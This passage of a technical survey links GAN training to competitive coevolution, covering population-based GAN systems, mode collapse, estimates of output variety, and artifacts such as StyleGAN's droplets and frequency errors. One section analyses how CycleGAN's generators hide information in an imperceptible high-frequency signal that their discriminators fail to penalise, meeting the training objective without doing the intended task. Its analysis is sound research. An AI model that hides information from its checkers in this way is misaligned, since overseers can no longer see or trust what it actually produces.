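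The list leaves out cycling, although the strongest mathematical link between the two fields is between oscillating GANs and the replicator equation. Blair (2018) includes cycling in *Adversarial Training and GANs*, a university lecture that treats GANs as the coevolution of an artist and a critic. He describes oscillation as a GAN training for a long time and producing varied images without improving, and compares this to the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

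### What a GAN has that most coevolving populations lack

A discriminator must score real pictures high and generated ones low, and the real pictures don't change. The numbers game has no such fixed reference. Real data limit relativism in a GAN only while the discriminator is close to optimal, because the loss then measures the distance between generated and real data.

The generator also receives more information than an evolving individual, which receives only a fitness score. The gradient that passes through the discriminator indicates how to change every pixel. This makes it practical to train millions of weights, but it restricts the generator to small steps along the discriminator's current gradient.

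A population holds several solutions at once, and if one fails, another can replace it. An ordinary GAN has one generator and one discriminator, with no replacement for either.

This last difference depends on what counts as the population. If each network is an individual, a GAN consists of two populations with one member each, and mode collapse is an individual's loss of abilities. The generator can also be treated as a population of pictures, in which case mode collapse means that the pictures have become too alike. Blair's lecture reflects this second view when it lists minibatch discrimination as a form of "fitness sharing", an older evolutionary technique that reduces an individual's fitness according to how many others are close to it. Minibatch discrimination also adds up how close each picture is to the rest of its batch, but the discriminator learns how much weight to give the total.

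### A network whose outputs form a population

Jordan Pollack, one of the inventors of the numbers game, later tested whether a neural network's outputs behave like an evolving population. In *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models*, Moran and Pollack (2018) built a small network with ten hidden units that turns a list of random numbers into a strategy for a game. Different lists can give different players, just as they can give different pictures in a GAN. At each training step, they drew two batches of 2,048 players from the network, matched them in pairs, and adjusted the weights to raise the payoffs of one batch. They held the other batch fixed while calculating the adjustment, because the network could otherwise have raised payoffs by making the opponents play worse.

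The experiments began with Hawk-Dove, a standard game in evolutionary theory. Two hawks injure each other, a hawk drives off a dove and takes the whole prize, and two doves share it. Suppose a hawk gets −25 against a hawk and 50 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 15 against a dove. If hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a hawk gets 50 − 75*p* on average and a dove gets 15 − 15*p*. These are equal at *p* = 7/12. Hawks do better than doves below that share and worse above it, so an evolving population returns to 7/12 from any mixture.

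Moran and Pollack started the network from five different mixtures, and it also approached 7/12 hawks each time and stayed close, with small fluctuations. When each individual had to play an almost pure strategy, the network reached this proportion by dividing its inputs into a hawk region and a dove region. When individuals could mix the two strategies, they all became much alike, playing hawk between about 53% and 68% of the time.

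The noisy iterated prisoner's dilemma is harder because the population never settles into a fixed mix of strategies. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and noise flips 1% of their moves. The population has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (which copies the opponent's last move) and anti-tit-for-tat (which does the opposite). Under the replicator equation, their shares keep rising and falling, but not in a simple cycle.

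With almost pure strategies, the network's better runs reproduced the order of these rises and falls, but many peaks were too high and lasted too long. As the swings grew, some runs ended up with almost nothing but tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat. That mixture is nearly stable under the replicator equation too, but the network reached it too early and stayed there for long periods, partly because its units had saturated and passed back almost no gradient. Runs that began with identical shares turned out very differently. Moran and Pollack show four of them, chosen to illustrate different degrees of success, and do not report how often the network succeeded.

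When individuals could mix strategies, the network failed completely and moved steadily towards universal defection. Moran and Pollack traced this to shared weights. Defectors thrive as long as there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. Tit-for-tat does well mainly against itself, so it can overtake defectors only if it is still reasonably common when the cooperators have nearly died out. In the replicator equation, unconditional cooperators decline quickly and tit-for-tat declines only briefly. In the network, the gradients at the output also corresponded to different speeds, but the same internal weights controlled both outputs. The two strategies therefore declined together, never differing by more than a fraction of a percentage point, and tit-for-tat had disappeared by the time the cooperators had.

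The coupling through shared weights is closely related to the coupling in the particle model of Durr and colleagues. Moran and Pollack compare the loss of strategies to mode collapse, but their set-up has no discriminator and no real data to determine which strategies ought to be present. It is useful because the game and payoffs are the same as in the replicator model, so any difference must come from the network or its training. Shared weights are probably not the only cause. Moran and Pollack used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, and this alone would stop the strategies' shares from changing at the speeds given by the replicator equation.

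### An evolutionary rerun of the two-Gaussian model

Al-Dujaili and colleagues did the reverse experiment, taking a simple GAN and training it by evolution. They chose the model of Li and colleagues, in which the generator has two adjustable means and the discriminator is a pair of intervals. They kept ten generators and ten discriminators, and repeated these steps for 100 generations:

1. Score every generator against every discriminator, and use the totals as fitness.
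2. Select individuals, with a preference for the fitter ones.
3. Add random noise with a step size of 1 to their parameters, and keep a changed version if it is fitter.

Each experiment consisted of 120 runs, and a run counted as a success if its best generator ended within 0.1 of the true distribution. Evolution often succeeded, even when the two starting means were about equal, a case in which every gradient method in Li and colleagues' experiments had failed.

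Random mutation alone could explain much of this. Gradient steps cannot separate two equal means, but adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each leaves them more than 0.1 apart about 94% of the time. A small random change would also have separated the means of a gradient learner, although gradient training often failed even when the means started out unequal.

The search space is also very small, with starting means between −10 and 10. By Li and colleagues' measure, a generator succeeds if both its means are within 0.25 of the true ones, so a blind guess in that range succeeds about once in 800 tries. A run of 100 generations with ten generators tries about 1,000 mutants, and 1,000 blind guesses would include at least one success about 71% of the time. Blind guessing would still need some way to identify the best guess, which the discriminators provide here. Even so,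 success in this model proves little without a comparison with random search, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not make.

Their test of discriminator collapse fixed the generator's means at −1 and 2.5 for the whole run and evolved only the discriminators, starting from intervals that gradient steps would shrink to nothing. The discriminators escaped this collapse and came close to the best possible intervals. Because the generator never changed, this was ordinary evolution against a fixed test rather than coevolution, and large random steps are enough to explain the result. In Li and colleagues' example, an interval's left end has to move about 1 to the left before the interval scores better than it did at the start. A mutation with a standard deviation of 1 moves it that far about one time in six, whereas small gradient steps never do. An interval with zero width can also widen again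 at the next mutation.

A population could still have helped in the full experiment. A generator that faces ten discriminators still gets useful scores if one of them collapses. Separating this benefit from the effect of mutation would require testing a single mutating pair, and ten pairs that take gradient steps. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran neither test, although they present the experiment as support for combining coevolution with gradient steps.

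### Lipizzaner

For images, Al-Dujaili and colleagues built Lipizzaner, a system that arranges GANs on a grid, as Hillis did with his sorting networks. Each cell holds one generator and one discriminator, and the edges of the grid join up so that every cell has four neighbours. In each generation, a cell copies its neighbours' networks, scores all the generators against all the discriminators, trains the selected ones by gradient descent, and keeps the best of each. Random mutation changes the learning rates but not the networks' weights. Cells run at their own pace, so a network may face opponents from earlier or later generations, which works a little like a hall of fame. The final product is a mixture of the generators in the best neighbourhood, and random mutation and selection also adjust each generator's share.

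Their first image tests used a two-by-two grid, so each cell had only two different neighbours. On handwritten digits, an ordinary GAN produced mostly 1s, 7s and 9s after 400 generations, while Lipizzaner produced a wider range. On photographs of celebrity faces, a DCGAN collapsed and had not recovered ten generations later. Inside Lipizzaner, the same DCGAN recovered from a collapse within one generation, and in most experiments it never collapsed. Al-Dujaili and colleagues judged these results by eye from sample images and gave no counts or scores.

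The system's results could have simpler explanations than an evolutionary arms race. When a cell's generator collapses, the system can replace it with a neighbour's working copy. A mixture of several generators also tends to cover more digits than one generator, however they were trained. *Lipizzaner* (2018), the paper describing the system, credits the greater diversity of a population for overcoming mode and discriminator collapse. It reports that performance improved with grid size, up to 12 by 12 cells for digits and 6 by 6 for faces. Diversity is a plausible cause, but testing it requires removing parts of the system one at a time.

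### Removing selection and migration

Toutouh, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2020), in *Analyzing the Components of Distributed Coevolutionary GAN Training*, did this with handwritten digits. They switched off selection, migration (the copying of networks between cells), or both, and ran each version 30 times with the same number of training steps. The table gives average results on a three-by-three grid of cells. Class imbalance is 0 when all digits are equally common and about 0.9 when the generator makes only one digit.

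| Migration | Selection | FID (lower is better) | Class imbalance | Distance between generators' weights | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40.9 | 0.12 | 13.9 | 88 |
| yes | no | 43.6 | 0.12 | 72.7 | 87 |
| no | no | 51.2 | 0.14 | 110.0 | 38 |
| no | yes | 881.8 | 0.83 | 71.1 | 82 |

On this grid, migration accounted for most of the improvement, and adding selection made no statistically significant difference. Without selection, a cell uses its neighbours' networks only as training opponents, so the benefit must come from facing several opponents instead of one. Selection helped on larger grids. With 25 cells, the full system reached an FID of 28.7, compared with 39.1 for migration alone.

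When selection was used without migration, each cell received a few networks at the start and none afterwards, and the generators ended up making little more than a single digit. Toutouh and colleagues suggest that fitness depended too much on the quality of randomly chosen opponents, so selection no longer favoured the better generators. If so, this is relativism as defined in the numbers game, and a much clearer case of it than discriminator collapse.

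Toutouh and colleagues also concluded from these results that diversity is not enough to produce good pictures. The full system made the best pictures even though its generators had the most similar weights, and the isolated pairs, whose generators had the least similar weights, made worse ones. Selection alone gave about the same diversity of weights as migration alone but far worse pictures. Differences in weights are a poor guide to variety in the output, though, because networks with very different weights can draw the same digits. The isolated pairs also took less than half the time, so part of their disadvantage might disappear with equal computing time.

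How networks spread across the grid seems to matter little. *Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System* (Toutouh and O'Reilly, 2021) replaced the grid with a ring. With two neighbours on each side, the ring performed like the grid. With one on each side, good networks spread more slowly and the population stayed more diverse. With nine cells, this version had a better FID than the grid (35.5 against 40.4), but for the same amount of training the two did not differ significantly with 16 or 25 cells, or on faces and chest X-rays. It was also faster, since each cell had fewer networks to evaluate.

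### Several networks with and without selection

If facing several opponents is what helps, a group of generators and discriminators might do as well without any evolution. Casas and Toutouh (2025), in *Multi-population GAN Training*, tested this by comparing four ways of training a small group:

- **No selection.** Generators and discriminators change partners at random every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), and none dies out.
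- **Full replacement.** The fitter networks produce trained copies, which replace the whole previous generation.
- **Elitist.** The best networks survive, whether they are old or newly trained.
- **Tournament.** Old and new networks compete for places in small random contests.

The table shows median results over 30 runs for groups of five networks. In runs with selection, each generation also trained five new networks. One dataset has four well-separated clusters on a circle, and the other has eight randomly placed clusters, some of which overlap.

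| Method | Clusters covered, of 4 | Clusters covered, of 8 | FID on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 4 | 8 | 46.1 |
| No selection | 1 | 8 | 46.6 |
| Tournament | 1.5 | 8 | 48.5 |
| Elitist | 2 | 5 | 50.2 |

On the separated clusters, full replacement was clearly the best method, and having several networks did not by itself prevent collapse. Full replacement was still unreliable. With ten new networks per generation, the median run still covered 4 clusters, but about a quarter of the runs covered only one. On digits, all four methods produced all ten digits, and the FID gap of 0.5 between full replacement and no selection is smaller than the usual variation between runs of either method. The two forms of selection that let old networks survive had worse FIDs than no selection.

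Casas and Toutouh attribute the benefit of full replacement to exploration, because no early winner can dominate for long. Another factor, which fits the definition of focusing, is that the generators' fitness was their loss against the current discriminators. This loss doesn't directly reward covering every cluster, so a narrow generator that fools the current discriminators can keep its place under elitism, while full replacement at least forces it to keep changing.

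Two details of the study make the advantage of evolution look clearer than it is. The training budget was proportional to the number of new networks per generation, so the best configuration, with ten, had twice as much training as the version in the table. Casas and Toutouh also use an entropy measure of how evenly samples are spread over clusters, and they label lower values as better. However, an entropy of 0 means that every sample is in one cluster, and an even spread over eight clusters gives about 2.08. In one comparison on the eight clusters, they therefore describe a tournament result of 1.20 as better than an elitist result of 1.75, although the elitist version had the more even spread. Their main conclusion still holds after this correction, because full replacement reached about 2.0 on the eight clusters and up to 1.38 on the four, where the maximum is 1.39.

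### Selection by an outside standard

Survival of old winners may be harmful only when the score is relative. Costa and colleagues' COEGAN tests this idea by scoring generators by FID. They also ran the same system with random fitness values. Selection by FID gave a better and steadier FID on images of digits and clothing, and it also beat a DCGAN of similar size. They saw no mode collapse in any run, and argued that collapsed generators die out because they get a poor FID.

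These results are less impressive than they sound, because Costa and colleagues' system beat the DCGAN on FID, the same measure they used for selection. The DCGAN did better on the Inception score. An earlier version of the system, described in *Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Costa, Lourenço and Machado, 2019), also selected generators by FID, but some of its runs produced only about half the digits. That version tested each network against only three opponents, while the later one tested every generator against every discriminator.

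Sedeño, Chicano and Toutouh (2026), in *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs*, provide a more direct comparison. They train discriminators to detect generated digits and to classify real ones using only 100 labelled examples of each digit. Performance at detecting fakes depends on the current generators, whereas classification is tested on a fixed set of labelled digits. The method keeps discriminators that offer different trade-offs between the two tasks. An elitist version also carries the best networks over unchanged.

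With groups of five, elitism raised median accuracy on the fixed classification test from 85% to 90%, compared with 75% for an ordinary GAN of this type. It made no significant difference to the quality of the generated digits. We would expect this if old winners are worth keeping only when their scores remain valid against new opponents. Casas and Toutouh's contrary result came from generators with purely relative scores.

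Most of the improvement in the pictures did not require a population. Sedeño and colleagues also ran their method with just one generator and one discriminator, so that each step kept either the old network or its newly trained copy. This raised the similarity score for generated digits from 0.32 to 0.39, while larger groups scored between 0.38 and 0.41. These results suggest that much of the benefit came from being able to reject a bad training step, although the score is a poor measure of variety because it compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

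### Which remedies carried over

Training against several opponents was the technique that carried over most clearly from competitive coevolution to GANs. It helped even without selection, probably because a generator gains less from exploiting one discriminator's weakness when it also has to fool others. Copying from neighbours helped because it gives a collapsed network a way to recover. Minibatch discrimination works in a similar way to fitness sharing, but its results were inconsistent in the tests on rings and grids of clusters.

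Selection transferred less well to GANs. Hillis could test his sorting networks on a complete set of inputs, but a generator's loss only measures how it performs against the current discriminators. Selecting on that loss sometimes helped and sometimes did serious harm. Selection was safer when generators were scored using real data, through FID or labelled images, but many coevolving populations have no such data.

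Random mutation of the weights probably explains much of the success in the two-Gaussian model, but the image systems all train their weights by gradient descent instead. Costa and colleagues explain that deep networks have too many weights to evolve. The useful part of a random step is the part that lies along the gradient. With *n* weights, it averages about 1/√*n* of the step's length, which is 0.7 for two weights and 0.001 for a million.

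These experiments also don't show that a population is better than one well-tuned pair. Lipizzaner's average FID on handwritten digits was 28.7 with 25 cells, while Costa and colleagues cite 6.7 from a large comparison of ordinary GANs. The figures come from different networks and may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. The population experiments also used early GAN losses without gradient penalties, so they don't test whether evolution improves a newer recipe such as R3GAN's.

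## What trained image generators leave out and what their discriminators fail to penalise

Nobody can count the modes missing from generated photographs. Researchers have instead searched the output of full-size image generators for content that is rare or absent there but common in the data, and for flaws that remain after training.

Such a failure can have three causes. The generator may be too small, or its layers may not suit the task. The discriminator may be unable to detect the failure. Or the training objective may not reward anything better, so the failure would remain even with a perfect discriminator.

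A flaw in generated pictures can come from the generator, the discriminator or the objective, and each has its own test. We can test the generator by training it directly on target pictures, without a discriminator, to see whether it can avoid the flaw. We can test the discriminator by adding the flaw to real pictures and checking whether their scores fall. To test the objective, we can calculate whether the loss is lower with the flaw or without it.

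A flaw counts as an *exploited* blind spot only if the generator could have avoided it, the discriminator does not penalise it, and it lowers the generator's loss. If the discriminator does not penalise a flaw but the flaw does not lower the generator's loss, it is *neglected*, like an ability that an individual in the numbers game loses because no current opponent tests it.

### Estimating variety from near-duplicates

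In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over one half, even though there are 366 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many different pictures a generator makes, a number they call the size of its support:

1. Draw *s* pictures from the generator.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
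3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the batch size at which about half the batches contain a duplicate.

If the generator makes *N* pictures, all equally likely, the chance of at least one match is about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

This reaches one half when *N* is about 0.72*s*², so Arora and Zhang use *s*² as a rule of thumb.

A DCGAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of about 400 pictures. Squaring the batch size puts its support, the number of distinct pictures it can generate, at roughly 160,000, and the birthday-problem formula puts it at 115,000. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which gives about 89,000 by the same formula. All three estimates are smaller than the training set. The closest training pictures looked different from the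 duplicates, so the generator had not simply memorised photographs.

A mixture of three generators did no better. ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to recover the random numbers behind a picture, needed batches of 1,000. That suggests a support of about a million images, which is five times the size of the training set but far below the variety Arora and Zhang expect among human faces.

Variety also differed between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 photographs per class, duplicates appeared in batches of 500 generated images of aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. For cars and frogs, they appeared in batches of only 50, which suggests that the GAN could produce only about 2,500 different pictures of each.

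The test measures how often two random outputs match, so it can underestimate how many different outputs a generator can produce. Suppose a generator makes one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 then has a 61% chance of containing that picture at least twice, and the rule of thumb would put the support at about 400. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is a failure of training. They also say their program probably missed some duplicates, so they treat their estimates as upper limits. The test doesn't work on blurry pictures, and it was inconclusive for bedrooms, where the most similar pairs shared a corrupted noise pattern that appeared in 43 of 900 pictures.

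The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. The celebrity photographs show about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 real ones would contain at least seven pairs of the same person on average. A fair judge therefore has to compare whole pictures, not just the faces. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to identify duplicates and estimated a support size of about 60,000, three times the size of its training set. Such a network recognises a person across different photographs, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Arora and Zhang's.

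Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator and left the other settings unchanged. The estimated variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. The same generator design could therefore produce more variety than it did against a small discriminator. This fits the theorem that a discriminator of limited size can't detect a lack of variety once the generator's output is varied enough, though Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test.

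### Objects missing from scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured what generated pictures leave out. They used a neural network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area each kind covered in the two sets.

A generator trained on photographs of churches made too few people, cars and fences. Among generators trained on bedrooms, WGAN-GP made too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, a newer model, matched the data on all three but still made too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues combined the differences into one distance, calculated like FID but from object areas. The distance from real bedrooms was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. The distance between two samples of real bedrooms was 5.6, so even StyleGAN's gap was larger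 than sampling error.

A low count could also mean that the generator draws people too badly for the labelling network to recognise them. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest picture to each that the generator's later layers could make. The whole generator can't make anything that its later layers can't, so it probably can't make an object that is missing from the closest match. On the generator's own pictures, the method recovered the original with over 99% accuracy. On real photographs, large human figures disappeared as if they had never been in the scene. A bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

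These results are strong evidence of what the generator can't draw, but not proof. The search favours settings close to those that the generator's early layers normally produce, so it could miss an unusual setting that would make the generator draw a person.

The original GAN loss offers one explanation for why a generator would leave people out instead of drawing them badly. Suppose a fifth of real church photographs include people and the discriminator is the best possible. The loss *V*, which the generator's training lowers, is then:

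| What the generator does | *V* |
|---|---|
| draws convincing people in a fifth of its pictures | −1.39 |
| never draws people | −1.24 |
| draws people in a fifth of its pictures, always unconvincingly | −1.11 |

An empty churchyard is a plausible photograph, so if the generator generates too many of them, the discriminator can lower their score only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.44. But it can reject a picture of an unconvincing person outright. A generator that can't draw convincing people therefore does better by leaving them out, even if the discriminator has no blind spot.

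If the generator leaves people out because it can't draw them convincingly, the main cause is a limit of the generator, and the loss determines what form the failure takes. This would also differ from focusing in coevolution, because the generator's score would improve immediately if it could draw convincing people. Bau and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they left open why the church generator neglected people but not fountains, which are rarer in the data. Rarity alone can't explain that difference, but the difficulty of drawing people might.

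### The droplets in StyleGAN's pictures

Most pictures from the original StyleGAN contain a blob that looks like a drop of water. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found that even when the blob is hard to see in the finished picture, it is present inside the generator from the 64 × 64 pixel stage onwards. They called this puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent flaw.

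Karras and colleagues traced the droplet to a normalisation step. Each layer of the generator produces many grids of numbers, called feature maps. The normalisation step rescales each map separately to a set average and spread, which can erase information about the maps' relative strengths. The researchers suspected that the generator preserves this information by creating a tall spike in one small area.

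The generator could adjust the size of a spike to control the strength of everything else in the map, because the spike dominates the spread. In a map of 64 × 64 numbers with a spread of 1, raising a single number to 640 increases the spread to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the other numbers to a tenth of their size. A spike of 1,280 shrinks them to a twentieth.

The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation. They also disappeared when the normalisation was replaced with a method that rescales each map by its expected spread instead of its measured one, so that a spike no longer affects the scaling. The original StyleGAN's pictures also support their explanation, since perhaps 0.1% of them lacked the droplet and those were severely corrupted.

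Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, proposed that droplets start by accident. StyleGAN adds random noise at every layer, and with hundreds of maps per layer, one is likely to contain a few unusually high numbers. Normalisation then amplifies them. If the high numbers fill a fraction α of the map and the rest are close to zero, their average after normalisation is about

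$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

Four pixels in a 32 × 32 map would end up with values of about 16, while those in a facial feature filling a quarter of the map would end up at 1.7.

Tan and colleagues reran the generator with the same face and different noise. The face hardly changed, but the droplet moved. Switching off the unit most responsible for the droplet also moved it instead of removing it.

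These tests explain where the droplet appears better than why it exists. If the generator needs a spike somewhere, noise could determine its position, and another spike could replace the first if it disappears. Tan and colleagues also ran the switching-off tests on a StyleGAN trained without noise inputs, and droplets still appeared, so added noise can't be necessary for them. The corrupted pictures without droplets are also easier to explain if the generator uses the spike, but they don't prove that it arose for that purpose. Later layers might have come to depend on a spike that began by accident.

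The droplet is therefore only a possible case of an exploited blind spot. It probably helped the generator, but with the original normalisation the generator may have had no good way to avoid it. The discriminator may also have penalised the droplet even though it remained after training, since a generator will keep a flaw that lowers its score if removing the flaw would lower the score more. Pasting droplets into real photographs and checking whether the discriminator's scores fall would test this directly.

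Replacing the normalisation removed the droplets, which had appeared in nearly every picture, but barely changed FID on faces, from 4.40 to 4.39. Karras and colleagues note that FID relies on a classifier that responds more to texture than to shape, and they show generators with identical FIDs but clearly different picture quality.

The same work describes another flaw with a simpler cause. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the pictures lacked some of the finest detail and looked like sharpened versions of smaller ones. Doubling the number of feature maps in the high-resolution layers made those layers contribute much more, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.84. This suggests that the networks were too small, but it doesn't show whether the generator or the discriminator was the limit, because Karras and colleagues enlarged both.

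### Fine detail

Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies, with only a few waves across the picture, carry the broad shapes, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. High frequencies are usually weak in photographs.

Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, reduced each picture to its power at each frequency, which discards almost everything about what the picture shows. Using only this, logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, separated StyleGAN2's faces from real ones with 98% to 99% accuracy on the pictures used to train the classifier. StyleGAN2 had the best FID on these faces at the time, but its pictures contained too much power at the very highest frequencies.

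Two studies of discriminators appear to give opposite explanations for such errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, argued that discriminators barely respond to high frequencies. They changed the strength of high-frequency bands in 1,000 real pictures, and the average score from StyleGAN's discriminator stayed about the same unless the change covered a wide band. They blamed the discriminator's layers that shrink the picture. If a layer blurs the picture before shrinking it, it removes the high frequencies; otherwise, it mixes them with lower ones.

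Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies. When they replaced the high frequencies of real 32 × 32 photographs, the discriminator gave consistently lower scores if the replacements came from a generated picture than if they came from another real photograph. In some examples, the discriminator gave the high frequencies alone the same score as the whole picture but gave the low frequencies a different score, even though the low frequencies looked much more like the original.

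High frequencies are usually faint in photographs, which makes it hard to tell which of the two properties a discriminator handles poorly. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) separated them in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* by making artificial pictures with one strong low-frequency band and one equally strong high-frequency band. They then removed the generator and adjusted the pixels directly, using only the discriminator's gradient. Both bands took shape at about the same speed. The discriminator gave poor guidance wherever the pattern was faint, at any frequency. Discriminators can therefore seem insensitive to high frequencies in photographs when they actually respond poorly to faint ones.

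| Study | Discriminator | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | StyleGAN's | changed the strength of real high frequencies | scores barely moved |
| Li and colleagues | SNGAN's, for 32 × 32 pictures | swapped in generated high frequencies | scores fell |
| Schwarz and colleagues | a reduced Progressive GAN's, for 64 × 64 pictures | rebuilt pictures from the discriminator's gradient | strong high frequencies learned well, faint ones poorly |

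Both findings can hold, because a discriminator may not respond to a moderate change in a faint pattern but may still respond to the unusual patterns that a generator leaves at the same frequencies. "High frequency" also means different things at different picture sizes. In some of their examples, Li and colleagues set the boundary for high frequency at ten waves across the picture. In a 32-pixel picture, those waves are about three pixels long and carry the edges of objects, while in a 1,024-pixel picture they would be about 100 pixels long and carry broad shapes. Picture size can't be the whole explanation, though, because swapping only the finest patterns also changed the scores.

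The two proposed remedies work together, although they seem contradictory. Chen and colleagues added a small classifier that evaluates each picture's frequency profile. Li and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of both real and generated pictures before they reached the discriminator. On CIFAR-10, the added classifier lowered SNGAN's FID from 20.05 to 16.73, filtering lowered it to 18.54, and the two together lowered it to 15.40. In the combined version, only the main discriminator received filtered pictures, so it could evaluate content while the added classifier evaluated frequencies.

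FID is weak evidence here because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the network used to compute it also loses some high-frequency information. A stronger test would apply both the change in strength and the swap to the same discriminator.

Some errors in generated images come from the generator's design. To enlarge a picture, a generator may insert zeros between pixels and fill them in with later layers, which tends to leave a checkerboard pattern. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that Chandrasegaran and colleagues largely removed the high-frequency errors of GANs by replacing this method in the generator's last enlargement step.

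To test whether a generator could correct the checkerboard pattern by itself, Schwarz and colleagues trained generators to reproduce ten specific pictures without a discriminator. A loss based on squared pixel errors left the checkerboard in place, because squared error weights each frequency in proportion to its power. If a pattern has a hundredth of another's amplitude, getting it completely wrong adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the loss. When they added a loss on the logarithm of the power, which gives faint frequencies more weight, the same kind of generator removed the excess.

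So these generators could avoid the checkerboard, but the pixel loss hardly penalised it. A survey, *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), similarly says that training objectives often neglect frequency. That claim is too simple for GANs, because their ideal objective requires the generated pictures to match the data in every respect, including frequency. Any neglect must come from the discriminator, which only approximates that objective. None of these studies shows that a generator gains from its high-frequency errors, so the errors are better described as neglected than exploited.

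### CycleGAN's hidden signal

A generator can gain from faint high-frequency patterns if it uses them to carry information. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a case. CycleGAN is a system that translates between two kinds of picture without matched examples. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, *F*, turns photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results look realistic. To make each map correspond to its photograph, training also includes a reconstruction loss, which compares the original photograph *x* with the result of translating it to a map and back:

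$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

The reconstructed photographs included details that seemed to be missing from the maps. In one example, the original photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked plain.

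Adding noise to the maps with a standard deviation of just 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied little between neighbouring pixels, had far less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, high-frequency signal rather than in the visible map.

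A 256 × 256 colour picture has plenty of room for such a signal. It contains 196,608 numbers, and if each can move up or down by one level, together they can store 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, which is enough for a small compressed photograph.

Chu and colleagues also found that *G* had become extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. They could add an imperceptible pattern to almost any map and make *G* produce any photograph they chose. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on. They concluded that the two generators cooperate, with *F* hiding the information and *G* becoming better at recovering it. Like the chess players who lose deliberately as Black, the two generators together meet the written objective without doing the intended task.

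The training objective directly rewards hiding information in the map. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map without hidden information can't contain enough detail to reconstruct the photograph, but the reconstruction loss penalises any difference from the original. Hiding the missing details in the map reduces this loss, and the map still looks realistic.

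In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggested that the discriminators fail to prevent this because they never receive a real and a generated map of the same place, so they have to detect a faint signal without a correct map for comparison. They tried adding random noise to the translated picture before reconstruction, which destroys the signal during training. They also tried adding a discriminator that receives an original and its reconstruction together and has to tell which is which.

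They tested both remedies on a task that replaces one computer-generated actor with another. The table gives the average squared error of the translation and a measure of how sensitive the reconstruction is to noise.

| Method | Translation error | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| with noise during training | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| with the added discriminator | 23.6 | 2.4 |

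CycleGAN could therefore translate better once hiding information no longer helped it. Each picture in this task has one correct counterpart, so a translation without a hidden signal would lose little information, but the reconstructions were still very sensitive to noise. The mismatch between maps and photographs makes a hidden signal more useful, but one may also develop where the mismatch is small.

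This is the clearest case of an exploited blind spot in an image generator. The generators could do better, but the discriminators failed to penalise the hidden signal, and the signal lowered the reconstruction loss. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases across machine learning, in which systems satisfy their training objective without solving the task as intended. However, CycleGAN's reward for hiding information comes from the reconstruction loss, which ordinary GANs don't have.

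### What separately trained detectors find

If a classifier can reliably identify generated pictures, they must differ from real ones in some way that training didn't remove. In *Detecting Generated Images by Real Images Only*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such a difference in the noise left after a filter removes a picture's content. Averaged over many pictures, this noise had regular peaks at certain frequencies for several generators but not for photographs. The peaks varied between generators, so a detector trained on one generator's pictures may fail on another's. Bi and colleagues therefore trained their detector only on real photographs and had it flag anything that didn't resemble them.

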